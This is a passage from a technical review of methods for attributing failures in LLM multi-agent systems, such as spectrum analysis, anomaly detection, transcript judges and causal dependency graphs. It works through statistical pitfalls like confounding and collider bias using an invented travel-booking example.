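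- γ is the number of runs with the action divided by the number of runs in which its agent took part.

The last two terms keep busy agents from dominating the ranking. The α term is meant to raise the scores of actions that an agent keeps retrying, such as a web search that fails the same way each time, and its effect is large. Suppose the lodging agent takes 20 actions in each of the ten trips and writes the "for 2 nights" note once in each of the seven runs that contain it. Then K = 0.86, β = 0.035, γ = 0.7 and α = 1, so S is about 1.5. If the agent writes the note twice in the run being diagnosed, α rises to 7.6 and S to about 11.5. An action that occurs only once in that run cannot score above 4, however closely it is associated with failure. FAMAS therefore suits agents that retry a lot, but it puts errors that happen once at a disadvantage.

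The top-ranked item is also a group of similar steps that may appear in several places in the log. In the paper's example, steps 3 and 21 are the same kind of bad search. A developer may find the group more useful than a step number, but it is less precise than a transcript judge's answer.

Reading a log takes seconds, while FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure. For Magentic-One, the average was 248 minutes, including 136 for the reruns and 103 for turning logs into triples. The scoring took under a minute. Fewer reruns still give much of the benefit. With 5 reruns instead of 20, FAMAS identified the correct action in an average of 46 of the 184 failures, down from 54.

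Spectrum analysis also needs some successful runs. If every run fails, every action that occurs has the same failure rate, so Ochiai and Kulczynski2 rank actions only by how common they are. Tarantula cannot rank the actions at all, and Ge and colleagues blame this for the very poor results of the FAMAS version that used it. The method is a reasonable first pass for a task that an agent sometimes completes, if runs are cheap, have no lasting side effects and end in an automatic pass or fail. A team that already has many logs of the same task can skip the reruns. The scores can then guide a closer reading. *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (2025) puts suspicion scores into a model's prompt to focus it on the most suspicious lines of code, and the same could work for the steps of a trace.

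### Learning what success looks like

Anomaly-based methods learn from successful runs, which most organizations with a working agent have plenty of. They then score each step of a failed run by how much it differs from those runs. Several steps usually stand out. In an example from the survey *Agent System Operations* (2026), a policy agent changed a data format, then a tool agent's call failed, and then a verifier failed. All three steps look abnormal, and identifying the first as the cause is a separate task.

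*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector, OAT, on 100 successful runs without labels for individual steps. OAT represents each step as a vector taken from a language model's internal activations as the model produces the step. It treats a run as a continuous path through these vectors and trains a small neural network to reconstruct the paths of successful runs. The network receives the task's vector at the start and the run's direction all along the path. Without the direction, it would produce only one path from each starting point, but agents can often complete a task in several ways.

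For a failed run, the anomaly score of step t is the squared distance between the actual vector and the network's reconstruction ĥ:

eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

OAT can flag a fixed number of top-scoring steps, or every step that scores above a threshold set from successful runs held back from training. If 90% of the steps in those runs score below the threshold, OAT would flag about 22 steps in a run as long as the Fort Lauderdale trip, even if every step were normal. Some extra flags are tolerable because Yeh and colleagues look for all the steps that contributed to a failure, including steps whose correction alone wouldn't have saved the run.

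OAT runs 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that prompt a language model, and it uses no tokens once trained. It needs internal activations, which providers of closed models generally don't expose. A separate open model can process the log instead, but the activations then come from that model rather than the agent that made the decisions.

*Error Trace Regression* adds the step number, combining it with how abnormal the step looks compared with healthy runs to estimate the probability that the run is bound to fail. This could give an early warning, but failure may not become predictable until well after the error that caused it.

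*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses anomaly scores only to choose what a judge should read. Its filter, DuoTrace, arranges a trace as a tree in which each step is a child of the step that invoked it. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on language-model-generated runs that passed an outcome check. The features include the agent, the operation, the text, its relation to the task and to earlier steps, and the token count.

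DuoTrace converts each step's reconstruction error into a standard score Z, relative to the other steps in the same trace, and adds a bonus if the step is more abnormal than its parent:

R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z_parent)

The bonus raises the rank of the step where the trouble starts. For example, with α = 1, a chain of three steps might have Z scores of 0.2, 1.5 and 1.8. The third step is the most abnormal, but its R is 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is lower than the second step's 1.5 + 1.3 = 2.8. DuoTrace keeps the top 20% of steps, together with their parents and direct children, and passes them to a judge such as ECHO. It would select 45 of the trip's 223 steps and then add their neighbors. Zhang and colleagues say that the scores guide the selection and don't establish causal responsibility.

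A filter can also discard the root cause, and is most likely to do so when the error looks plausible. The note at step 74 has a name, a price and a number of nights, just like a correct lodging note, so a detector trained on successful trips might not flag it.

The collection of successful runs also needs checking and can go out of date as agents and tasks change. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to OAT and introduces SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs instead. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, so SOAP finds the main directions along which step vectors vary and gives high scores to steps that fit a selected range of those directions poorly. It then passes part of later steps' scores back to the earlier steps they drew on, which it estimates from the model's attention weights. The training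 runs need no step labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a labelled validation set to choose the range of directions and other settings.

Anomaly detection makes most sense as a first pass for an agent that handles many similar tasks, such as routine customer requests. Normal behavior is well documented there, and even one model call per failure would become expensive. For a new agent, or one whose tasks vary widely, an unusual step may be a sensible response to an unusual request.

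## How associations point to the wrong step

A suspect list ranked by counts or anomaly scores can put the wrong step first, even with thousands of runs. More runs don't correct the error, because that step is associated with failure but doesn't cause it.

### A useful check that looks harmful

Suppose an agent can call a checking step before it submits its answer, and a developer has logs of 200 runs, half on hard tasks and half on easy ones. The numbers are invented.

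| Invented data | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 48 of 80 fail (60%) | 14 of 20 fail (70%) |
| Easy tasks | 2 of 20 fail (10%) | 16 of 80 fail (20%) |
| All tasks | 50 of 100 fail (50%) | 30 of 100 fail (30%) |

The check is associated with a failure rate 10 points lower on both hard and easy tasks. But in the bottom row, which combines them, the failure rate is 50% with the check and 30% without it. The Ochiai score from spectrum analysis is also higher for calling the check (0.56) than for skipping it (0.34). This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because the agent mostly checks when the task is hard. Hard tasks make up 80% of the runs with the check and only 20% of the runs without it.

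*Adjustment* corrects for this by giving both groups the same mix of tasks. If difficulty, d, is the only confounder, then

P(failure | do(check)) = Σ_d P(failure | check, d) × P(d)

Half of the tasks are hard, so running the check every time would give a failure rate of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. Never running it would give 45%, by the same calculation. The current rate is 40%, so a developer who believed the bottom row and removed the check would make more runs fail.

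The formula needs a measure of difficulty, which logs seldom contain. Comparing repeated runs of the same task avoids this problem, and FAMAS, the spectrum method, does this by rerunning the failed task 20 times. Other confounders can remain, though. For example, a search might return a garbled page in some reruns, making the agent more likely both to check and to fail.

### Patterns that come from the mix of tasks

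In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's ActBench measurement, the composition of the dataset looked like a finding about agents. They compared the channels that carry malicious content to agents in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs. Fixed rules identified the channel for 266 of its 300 pairs of tasks. The channel was a service response in 225 pairs and a local file or something similar in the other 41.

Service responses carried 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks, but they would account for about that share even if both channels were equally dangerous, since 225 out of 266 is 84.6%. The 84.9% share therefore does not by itself give developers a reason to concentrate on securing services.

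The adjusted odds ratio of 1.15 is a better comparison. It divides the odds of a successful attack through a service by the odds through a local file, so 1 would mean no difference. Its interval runs from 0.63 to 2.02, which includes 1 but also includes odds through a service that are twice as high or more than a third lower. The result therefore isn't evidence that the channels differ or that they are equal.

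The same data had a second problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could find the point where the agent first saw the malicious content in 96.65% of the service cases but only 69.31% of the others. Comparing success rates only among runs where this point is known would therefore exclude hardly any of the service cases but almost a third of the others. Before looking at outcomes, they had decided not to rank the channels if fewer than three kinds remained, and they kept to that decision.

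Pooling can also hide that an association differs in direction between groups. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested whether transcript length predicts failure in agents serving simulated airline and retail customers in the τ-bench benchmark. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen failed run is longer than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 if length carries no information. It was 0.640 for both domains together. For airline tasks it was 0.740, because failing agents worked longer before giving up, and for retail tasks it was 0.456, because failed runs were slightly shorter. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, so the true retail value may be 0.5. Even then, treating longer runs as more likely to have failed would not help a developer find failed retail runs.

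The mix of cases can also distort comparisons between attribution methods. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined AFTraj, a benchmark of 108 failures from deliberately injected errors and 55 natural failures. A simple word-based classifier that reads one turn at a time found the right step in 82 of the 163 cases, and so did GPT-4.1 reading the run so far.

| | Word classifier | GPT-4.1 |
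|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural failures | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The classifier scores 45.7 points higher on injected errors than on natural ones, but task type confounds this comparison because every coding failure in the set is injected and most of the natural failures come from agentic tasks. Among the 68 agentic failures alone, the gap shrinks to 12.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

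### Why late symptoms outrank early errors

A count can favor a later step over the origin even without confounding. In 1,000 hypothetical trips, an agent notes a hotel price, books a hotel, and then passes or fails. The note is wrong in 200 trips, and 160 of those end in a booking the traveler can't afford. Of the 800 trips with a correct note, 40 end in an unaffordable booking for unrelated reasons. Trips with an unaffordable booking fail 90% of the time and other trips fail 10% of the time, whether or not the note is correct.

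| Invented data | Trips | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong note | 200 | 148 | 74% |
| Correct note | 800 | 112 | 14% |
| Unaffordable booking | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Affordable booking | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The booking makes a difference of 80 points and the note only 60. This will happen in any chain of this kind. A wrong note raises the chance of an unaffordable booking from 5% to 80%, which is 75 points, and the note's association with failure is the product of the two links:

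0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

The first factor can't be larger than 1, so an error that acts only through a later step is never more strongly associated with failure than that step is. Each extra link weakens the association further.

An experiment would give the same ranking, because the booking is also a cause of failure. Correcting steps at random and measuring the results would show a larger effect for the booking than for the note. Methods that rank steps by the size of their causal effect therefore need a separate rule to find the origin of the failure. Experiments do help rule out symptoms that have no effect on the outcome, such as the closing apology that ranked first in the spectrum example.

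Adjusting for the booking as well as for difficulty would be a mistake, because a wrong note can cause a failure only through the booking. With the booking held fixed, the note appears to make no difference. Among trips with an unaffordable booking, 144 of 160 fail after a wrong note and 36 of 40 after a correct one, which is 90% in both cases. Among trips with an affordable booking, 4 of 40 fail after a wrong note and 76 of 760 after a correct one, which is 10% in both cases.

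Difficulty and the booking look alike in a table of logged variables. The order of events is usually enough to tell which one to adjust for, but the failure counts are not. Difficulty was set before the agent called the check, and the booking came after the note. Adjusting only for variables that were set before the suspect step avoids this particular error.

Anomaly scores can favor late steps for a related reason. An agent that has made a mistake keeps working from a corrupted context, so its later steps may look stranger than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this *downstream contamination*. In one of their examples, from TraceElephant, an agent misread the structure of a program and proposed the wrong fix. When each step was scored on its own, the highest score came four steps later, at the final turn, where the orchestrator only restated the wrong answer. Passing part of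 each later step's score back to the steps it depended on moved the peak to the mistake.

If scores were always too late, picking an earlier step would be an easy remedy. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tried several versions of it:

| Choice of step | Who&When, automatically built teams | CORRECT-Error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 39.15% | 61.38% |
| Highest score after a mild penalty for lateness | 40.74% | 61.62% |
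| Earliest of the five highest scores | 21.16% | 4.51% |
| Later scores passed back along dependencies | 47.62% | 61.78% |

CORRECT-Error is a set of 2,226 mostly short failed runs. The third row is a harsh test, since these Who&When logs have at most ten steps and the earliest of any five steps will nearly always be close to the start. The second row is more informative, because a mild preference for earlier steps should have fixed more than it did if most of the wrong answers had been too late. Passing scores back along dependencies corrected about five more of the 63 Who&When test logs but made almost no difference on CORRECT-Error. Contamination therefore seems to be a problem in some logs but not the main source of error everywhere.

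The origin also isn't always the first step in the chain that leads to the wrong answer. *DeFA* (2026), a method that traces dependencies, gives an example from Who&When. A web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 output the resulting count. Step 19 depends on steps 12 and 16, but the annotators marked step 16, where the comparison went wrong. Tracing back as far as possible would lead to step 12, where the search had worked.

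### What a dataset of failures hides

Who&When, LongRCA Bench and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, which makes sense for benchmarks of failure attribution but distorts any count of which errors occur together.

Suppose an agent makes error A in 20% of runs and error B in 20%, independently of each other, and either one is enough to make the run fail. Nothing else causes failures. In 1,000 invented runs, the expected numbers are:

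| Invented data | B occurs | B doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 40 fail | 160 fail |
| A doesn't occur | 160 fail | 640 succeed |

Across all 1,000 runs, A occurs in 20% of the runs with B and 20% of the runs without B. Among the 360 failures, A still occurs in 20% of the runs with B (40 of 200), but it occurs in all 160 runs without B. Excluding the 640 successes therefore changes the correlation between the two errors from 0 to −0.8.

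This happens because A or B caused each of these failures, so any run without B must contain A. Statisticians call failure a *collider* here because both errors cause it, and selecting runs by the value of a collider creates an association between its causes. A developer who saw only the failures might conclude that error A protects the agent from error B, and might hesitate to fix A. Labels strengthen the effect when annotators may mark only one root cause per run, because A and B are then never marked together, even in the 40 runs that contain both.

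Failed runs alone also can't show whether an error is common in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types derived from 150 traces. The MAST paper reported that verification failures were frequent in successful runs too. Without successful runs for comparison, a common but mostly harmless error can look like a leading cause.

### Whether the criticism applies to transcript judges

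In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call current diagnostic tools "fundamentally inadequate" because they rely on statistical correlations. They argue that confounders such as task complexity, agent settings and changes in the performance of outside services produce many false associations, so the tools flag symptoms instead of causes. As evidence, they cite the low accuracy of existing methods on Who&When, where the best one located the right step in 17.1% of cases.

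The criticism is sound for statistics pooled over many tasks, as the example of the check shows. But the accuracy figure doesn't support it, because that figure comes from transcript judges, which don't compute correlations. A judge given the Fort Lauderdale log has data on one traveler, one budget and one set of agents. The budget's tightness never varies in that log, so it can't create a spurious correlation there.

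A common cause can still mislead a judge within a single log. The lodging agent's five wrong notes probably all came from the missing unit at step 72, but a judge could easily conclude that the mistake at step 73 led to the one at step 74. This is ordinary confounding, but to correct for it the judge has to notice the missing unit rather than make a statistical adjustment.

The more general weakness of a transcript judge is that it never tests the alternative, such as what the team would have done with the right price. Some judges have explicit instructions to consider this. For each plausible root cause, DeFA's adjudicator assesses whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether doing so would have turned the failure into a success. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another system, AgentLocate, that also defines the decisive step by what a correction would change and has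 its judge infer this from the log. These instructions probably help, but the judge is still predicting the effect of a correction.

Trained judges are different because they learn patterns across many logs. Xu and Gao found a clear example of such a pattern in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When whose makers inject one error into each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. In 310 of the 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error. This was an artifact of the dataset, since the steps generated after the injection included no reasoning. A judge could therefore find the error in those runs by picking the last step with reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself.

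Xu and Gao trained two small open models on these labels, twice each, to produce four judges. These judges scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1 without such training scored 58.8%. Another model then filled the empty fields after each error with plausible reasoning about the task, leaving the error unchanged. The trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0.

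The injection was a confounder here because it determined both where the reasoning stopped and which step got the label. The criticism that existing tools ignore confounding therefore applies much more to pooled counts and judges trained on labels than to a general-purpose model reading one trace.

### Whether judges err early or late

The claim that judges mistake symptoms for causes often rests on examples. Ma, Zhu and colleagues describe a failed web search in which existing methods attribute the failure to the agent that reports "no results found", even though another agent's query was too narrow. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which studies language models that diagnose faults in cloud systems, includes a category for the same mistake. In its example, a web service logs an error in a downstream service, and the model concludes that the web service is the root cause. Both examples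 are believable, but they don't show how common the mistake is.

Counting late answers isn't enough either, because the count depends on where the labelled steps fall. The Magentic-One logs in Who&When average 51.6 steps, and the labelled step is on average number 15.2, counting from zero, so about 70% of the other steps come after it. A judge that guessed at random would be too late in about 70% of its errors, without any preference for symptoms. For the automatically built teams, the share is about 61%.

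On τ-bench, by contrast, Naagarajan and Streif report that a GPT-4o judge tended to choose an early root cause. The position of the labels can explain this without a bias toward early steps. Most failures in their runs were omissions, where the agent gave up while the goal was still achievable, and by convention they labelled the point where it gave up. For one agent on airline tasks, the average label was 98% of the way through the run, so almost any wrong answer would be early.

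They then told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, about the convention. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. On the first set, at least, most of the apparent error was a disagreement about which step to look for. Even so, a rule that always named the last step did better on both sets, with 88% and 67%. In their largest collection, only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which the goal was demonstrably impossible to achieve, so "too early" probably has no meaning for most of these runs.

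The judges in *AgentTrace* and RAFFLES tended toward opposite ends of the log, and the position of the labels doesn't easily explain either habit. The *AgentTrace* judge often chose the step where the failure appeared, perhaps because its prompt had pointed that step out. The RAFFLES judge initially favored the opening steps of long logs. The two judges also had different instructions and logs.

The ALFAgent experiment also gives some evidence about direction, because Xu and Gao changed the logs and tracked how the answers moved. When the trained judges were wrong, they always chose a step after the true error, mostly toward the end of the run. The untrained judges showed no such tendency. In 361 cases, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly named the last step that contained reasoning. When added text made the final step the last one with reasoning, none of those answers moved to it.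 This counts against a simple preference for the end of the log, but it doesn't rule out a preference for symptoms, because the added text was ordinary reasoning and not a visible failure.

LongRCA Bench provides weaker evidence on whether judges tend to pick steps near the end of a log. If they did, their accuracy should fall as the root cause gets farther from the end. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent decline in the benchmark's five sources, but accuracy was low at every distance, so a decline would be hard to detect.

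Some errors may depend more on how much of the log the judge reads. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, argue that judges settle on a plausible explanation too soon. They had a judge continue for three more turns, asking it each time to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it hadn't examined. The judge had to name the type of fault in 50 failed runs, whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608, compared with 0.479 when it was only asked to reconsider. For GPT-5.5, however, either instruction raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so the search for new evidence can't fully explain the gains.

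On the short Who&When logs, where the judge had already read nearly everything, the extra turns lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to pressure, since a model repeatedly told to doubt its answer may give up a correct one. Pushing a judge to look again is therefore a reasonable correction only for long logs.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, examined seven small open models to find the source of such errors. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognize the labelled step. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the short Who&When logs, the probe reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts. They conclude that the models contain information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their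 answers. They may be right, but only the probe learned from labelled examples, so part of the gap could come from annotators' habits or cues like the one in ALFAgent.

The study compares how often probes and prompts find the right step, but not whether their wrong answers fall before or after it, so it can't show whether judges tend to pick symptoms. The labels in *Failure as a Process* would allow a more direct test because they mark both the decisive error and the first observable sign of trouble in each run. One could compare how often a judge's wrong answer is that first sign with how often a random wrong answer would be.

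## Tracing causes through a dependency graph without rerunning the agent

A log usually contains enough detail to follow a wrong value from one step to the next. In the Fort Lauderdale trip, a reader can trace the planner's budget at step 86 back through the recommendation at step 83 to the wrong price in the note at step 74. *Dependency-graph* methods try to automate this search. They turn a trace into a graph whose nodes are steps or groups of steps, draw an edge wherever a later node used something from an earlier one, and search backward from the failure. Like a transcript judge, they need only the finished log. Most use a language model to place the edges.

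### How CHIEF turns a log into a graph

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CHIEF. A language model first divides the log into subtasks, such as choosing lodging or setting the budget. Each step must belong to exactly one subtask. To guide the model, CHIEF adds two similar tasks to the prompt from a library of 198 questions with worked solutions. The library comes from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same benchmarks that supplied the Who&When tasks. CHIEF excludes the task being diagnosed from these examples, but a developer with a deployed agent would rarely have examples that match so well.

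Within each subtask, the model summarizes what every agent observed, thought, did and produced. It then adds edges at three levels:

- An edge between consecutive subtasks means that one supplied data to the next or had to come before it.
- An edge between two agents in a subtask has one of six types. Most of them describe the use of information, such as relying on another agent's observation, and one describes control of a loop.
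- An edge between two steps names a piece of data, the step that produced it and the step that used it.

Edges between subtasks and between agents also carry "counterfactual patterns", which pair a possible upstream fault with the downstream symptom it would cause. In the trip example, one pattern might be that if the lodging agent misreads a price, the planner will overestimate the remaining budget. The model writes these patterns after reading the log, so they are hypotheses about one run.

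The benchmark only checks whether the whole task succeeded, so CHIEF also has the model write a test for each subtask. Wang and colleagues call this test a virtual oracle. It lists the subtask's goal, preconditions, key evidence to check and criteria for accepting the result. For the lodging subtask, the criteria might require a two-night stay whose total price leaves enough of the $1,200 for flights.

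CHIEF then goes through the subtasks from last to first. A model compares each subtask's output with its goal and acceptance criteria and marks the subtasks that fall short. Within those, it checks each agent against the preconditions and key evidence, then checks the individual steps of the agents it marks. This saves a lot of reading, but CHIEF doesn't check the agents or steps in a subtask that passes. The lodging subtask could easily pass, because the log lists $317 as the total for two nights, which fits the budget. The search would probably find the mistake only if the acceptance criteria required the agent to confirm whether the price was for one night.

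Wang and colleagues credit the oracles with making CHIEF less dependent on the correct answer, which their prompts can include. CHIEF's step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs was 29.31% with or without the answer. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) ran the released code with a different model, Opus-5, and got 27.59% with the answer and 18.97% without it, a difference of five logs out of 58. On the short logs, the answer made almost no difference in their rerun. The oracles may still be a useful substitute for the answer, but probably not with every model.

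### Separating the origin from the symptoms

The backward search produces a list of candidate steps, and CHIEF applies four screens to it:

1. *Local attribution* looks for an earlier step that explains the candidate's error. If there is none, and the candidate had valid inputs, the error started there.
2. *Planning-control attribution* deals with loops. A planner that keeps giving the same instruction despite error signals is responsible. If the planner changes its approach sensibly and the other agent keeps failing, the other agent is responsible.
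3. *Data-flow attribution* follows the data edges back to the step where valid inputs first became a wrong result.
4. *Deviation-aware attribution* discounts an error if a later step corrected it and the run met the oracle's criteria again.

Wang and colleagues give two examples of loops. In one, a browsing agent reported that version 1 of a product was out of date and supplied a link to version 2, but the planner kept ordering searches about version 1. In the other, the planner asked for a 24-hour shop with self-service printing, and the browsing agent ignored the self-service requirement even after the planner repeated it. CHIEF attributes the first loop to the planner and the second to the browsing agent.

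Suppose the backward search on the hotel trip has picked out steps 74, 83 and 86. An earlier step explains the errors at steps 83 and 86. There is no loop, the $317 traces back to step 74, and no later step corrects it. The screens should therefore leave only step 74. That answer would be wrong on LongRCA Bench, where the label is step 73. Even a perfect data trace would miss the label by one step, because the price noted at step 73 never reached the itinerary.

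In practice, CHIEF runs all four screens in one prompt that also contains the entire log. Nothing forces the model to apply the screens in order, and it could choose a step from the log first and then use the screens to justify it. The prompt also breaks ties in favor of the step that first makes recovery difficult, rather than the earliest deviation. This rule is closer to TraceElephant's definition of the root cause than to Who&When's earliest decisive error, which CHIEF adopts in its formal definition. In the trip example, the rule might move the blame from the note to the recommendation.

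### What CHIEF's ablation isolates

An *ablation* removes parts of a method to measure how much each contributes. In this ablation, every version of the method received the correct answer to the task.

| Version | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step | Automatically built teams, agent | Automatically built teams, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in one prompt, no graph | 50.0% | 5.2% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
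| Graph only | 37.9% | 19.0% | 66.7% | 24.6% |
| Graph and oracles | 51.7% | 22.4% | 61.1% | 34.1% |
| Graph and screens | 50.0% | 22.4% | 65.1% | 27.0% |
| Graph, oracles and screens | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |

The oracles and the screens seem to depend on each other. On the short logs from automatically built teams, adding the oracles to the graph raises step accuracy by 9.5 points and adding the screens raises it by 2.4, but adding both raises it by 27.4. This is probably because the screens work well only on a short list of good candidates, which the oracles provide.

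The graph's contribution is harder to measure. No version combines the oracles and screens without the graph, so the full method might do nearly as well with a plain list of subtasks. On the Magentic-One logs, the graph on its own lowered agent accuracy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to too much structural information. No version used deliberately wrong edges either, so the table doesn't show whether the edges have to be correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that invented edges could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

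The full method used about 55,000 tokens per Magentic-One log, 2.6 times as many as a single prompt but about an eighth of what FAMAS needed for its repeated runs.

### The reversed edges of Ma and colleagues

Ma and colleagues, who criticized existing tools for relying on correlations, use a more statistical method. They look first for the responsible agent and then for the critical step among its actions. In their survey, Qi and colleagues treat this method as causal inference and describe some other graph-based work as only "causal-adjacent".

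The agent stage begins with a data dependency graph, in which an edge runs from one node to another if the first one's output is part of the second one's input. Ma and colleagues then reverse every edge, a rule they call *performance causal inversion*. They argue that information and performance effects travel in opposite directions. But in their own example, agent A collects data and passes it to agent B, which analyzes it. If A's data are wrong, B's analysis fails. The cause is A and the effect is B, so the causal edge should run from A to B, as the data edge already does. Their formula turns it around:

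data edge A → B becomes causal edge B → A

The direction matters because the next formula calculates each agent's performance from that of its parents, the nodes whose edges point to it. In the reversed graph, the collector's performance depends on that of the analyst, which starts work later. For the trip, the model would predict that correcting the recommendation at step 83 changes the note at step 74, and that correcting the note does not change the recommendation.

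Reversing the edges would make sense for a service call graph, which engineers use to monitor web services. When a shop's checkout calls a payment service, the edge runs from the checkout to the payment service. The checkout waits for a reply, so a slow payment service slows the checkout, and the effect travels against the edge. The idea may have come from there, but this is a guess, since Ma and colleagues don't mention call graphs when they explain it. Their data edges already run from the producer of the data to its user, so reversing them is a mistake if the edges are supposed to represent causes.

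Some agent logs contain call edges. An orchestrator that sends a browsing agent to find a page depends on what that agent returns, just like the checkout. But the browsing agent also depends on the instruction, so reversing the edge would hide a bad instruction. It is simpler to record the instruction and the reply as separate steps, so that every edge runs forward in time.

Ma and colleagues, however, report that the reversal helps. On the automatically built teams, removing it lowered agent accuracy from 48.5% to 40.7% and step accuracy from 36.2% to 28.1%. The reversal may help because a program that starts at a symptom and follows the reversed edges moves upstream. The paper describes the reversal as a way to trace failures back to their origins. Helping a search in this way would not make the edges causal.

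The difference could also be noise. The experiments split Who&When into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data, which leaves about 13 test logs from automatically built teams. If the ablation used only those, 8.1 points is about one log. The scores are averages over five runs, but the ablation table doesn't give their spread. Removing the *context vector*, a summary of possible confounders that belongs to the step stage, also lowered agent accuracy by 7.8 points, the same as removing the reversal. This is odd because the agent stage comes first and, as described, doesn't use the vector. The ablation therefore only weakly supports the rule, which contradicts its own example.

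### Scoring agents and steps

To choose the responsible agent, Ma and colleagues calculate a *bottleneck score*:

score = φ × (Y_cf − Y_original) × I

Here φ is the agent's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of its contribution to the team. Y_original is the actual result, and Y_cf is the simulated result if the agent had performed normally. I appears to be 1 when the simulated result reaches a success threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the trip scored 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If the lodging agent has φ = 0.3 and a simulated result of 0.8, its score is 0.24. A planner with φ = 0.5 but a simulated result of 0.4 scores 0, because the trip would still have fallen below the threshold if the planner had performed normally.

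The step stage uses an algorithm called CDC-MAS. It describes each step by its technical complexity, its interactions with other agents, its timing and the semantic quality of its output. A neural network combines features of the task, the agents' settings and the changing conditions of the run into the context vector. The algorithm then performs *causal discovery*, inferring a causal graph from patterns of association. It tests whether two variables are still associated after accounting for the context vector, and builds the graph from the links that remain. It also uses the context vector to help decide which way each edge points.

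CDC-MAS then estimates each step's effect on the failure. It multiplies the strengths of the edges along each path from the step to the outcome, adjusts for context and adds the results across paths. Each extra link usually shrinks the product, as with the associations in the invented hotel data, so a symptom can rank above the root cause.

The final ranking also includes a confidence estimate and the expected benefit of correcting the step:

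Δ = E[Y | do(X = optimal)] − E[Y | X = observed]

Both terms are average outcomes, but the second doesn't use the *do* operator. A confounder such as task difficulty can therefore still affect that term, so Δ may include some of the confounding the method is supposed to remove.

### Whether agent logs meet the theorem's assumptions

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee that CDC-MAS recovers the true causal structure as the amount of data grows without limit, if three assumptions hold.

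The *causal Markov property* means that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects can provide further information about it. This holds among the recorded variables only if the record includes their common causes. Who&When logs don't include the full input that each agent received, so two steps can share a cause that isn't in the log.

*Faithfulness* is the assumption that every causal effect leaves an association in the data. Effects that cancel out violate it, which can easily happen in agents that repair mistakes. If a checker catches every wrong price, a wrong price both damages the plan and triggers the repair, so the outcome looks unrelated to the wrong price. Copying is also a problem, because if recommendations always repeat the price in the note exactly, no independence test can determine whether the planner's budget depended on the note or the recommendation.

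Judging by its role in the method, *contextual sufficiency* requires the context vector to account for all confounding. A vector built from recorded features can reflect unrecorded confounders, such as changes in the performance of outside services, only to the extent that they affect the logged data.

The lack of data is an even bigger obstacle. Who&When has 184 runs from 127 systems, and 126 of them contributed one run each. Step 5 of one run has little in common with step 5 of another, so there are hardly any repeated observations of the same variable. Pooling steps with similar features would give the tests more data, but the resulting graph would relate properties such as complexity and timing rather than the note at step 74 and the recommendation at step 83. Every run in the dataset also failed, so unless the method adds simulated successes, the outcome never varies and nothing can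 be associated with it. The theorem may be correct, but it gives little reason to trust a graph built from logs like these.

### A repair experiment with real reruns

Ma and colleagues also tested whether their diagnoses were useful, this time by rerunning the agents. They produced a report on each of 50 failed Who&When runs. An example diagnosis is that a browsing agent failed at step 3 because its instruction was ambiguous. GPT-4o used each report to write a repair, such as changing "search for Oscar-winning films" to "search for 2023 Oscar-winning films", and the agents then continued from the repaired step.

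| Type of failure | No repair | Random repair | Repair based on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt failures | 12.5% | 15.2% | 35.4% |
| Tool failures | 18.2% | 21.3% | 40.2% |
| Overall | 15.4% | 18.3% | 37.8% |

Success rates rose from 15.4% to 37.8% with targeted repairs but only to 18.3% with random ones, so the diagnoses evidently contained something useful. This is better evidence than the ablation because the outcomes come from agents that actually ran.

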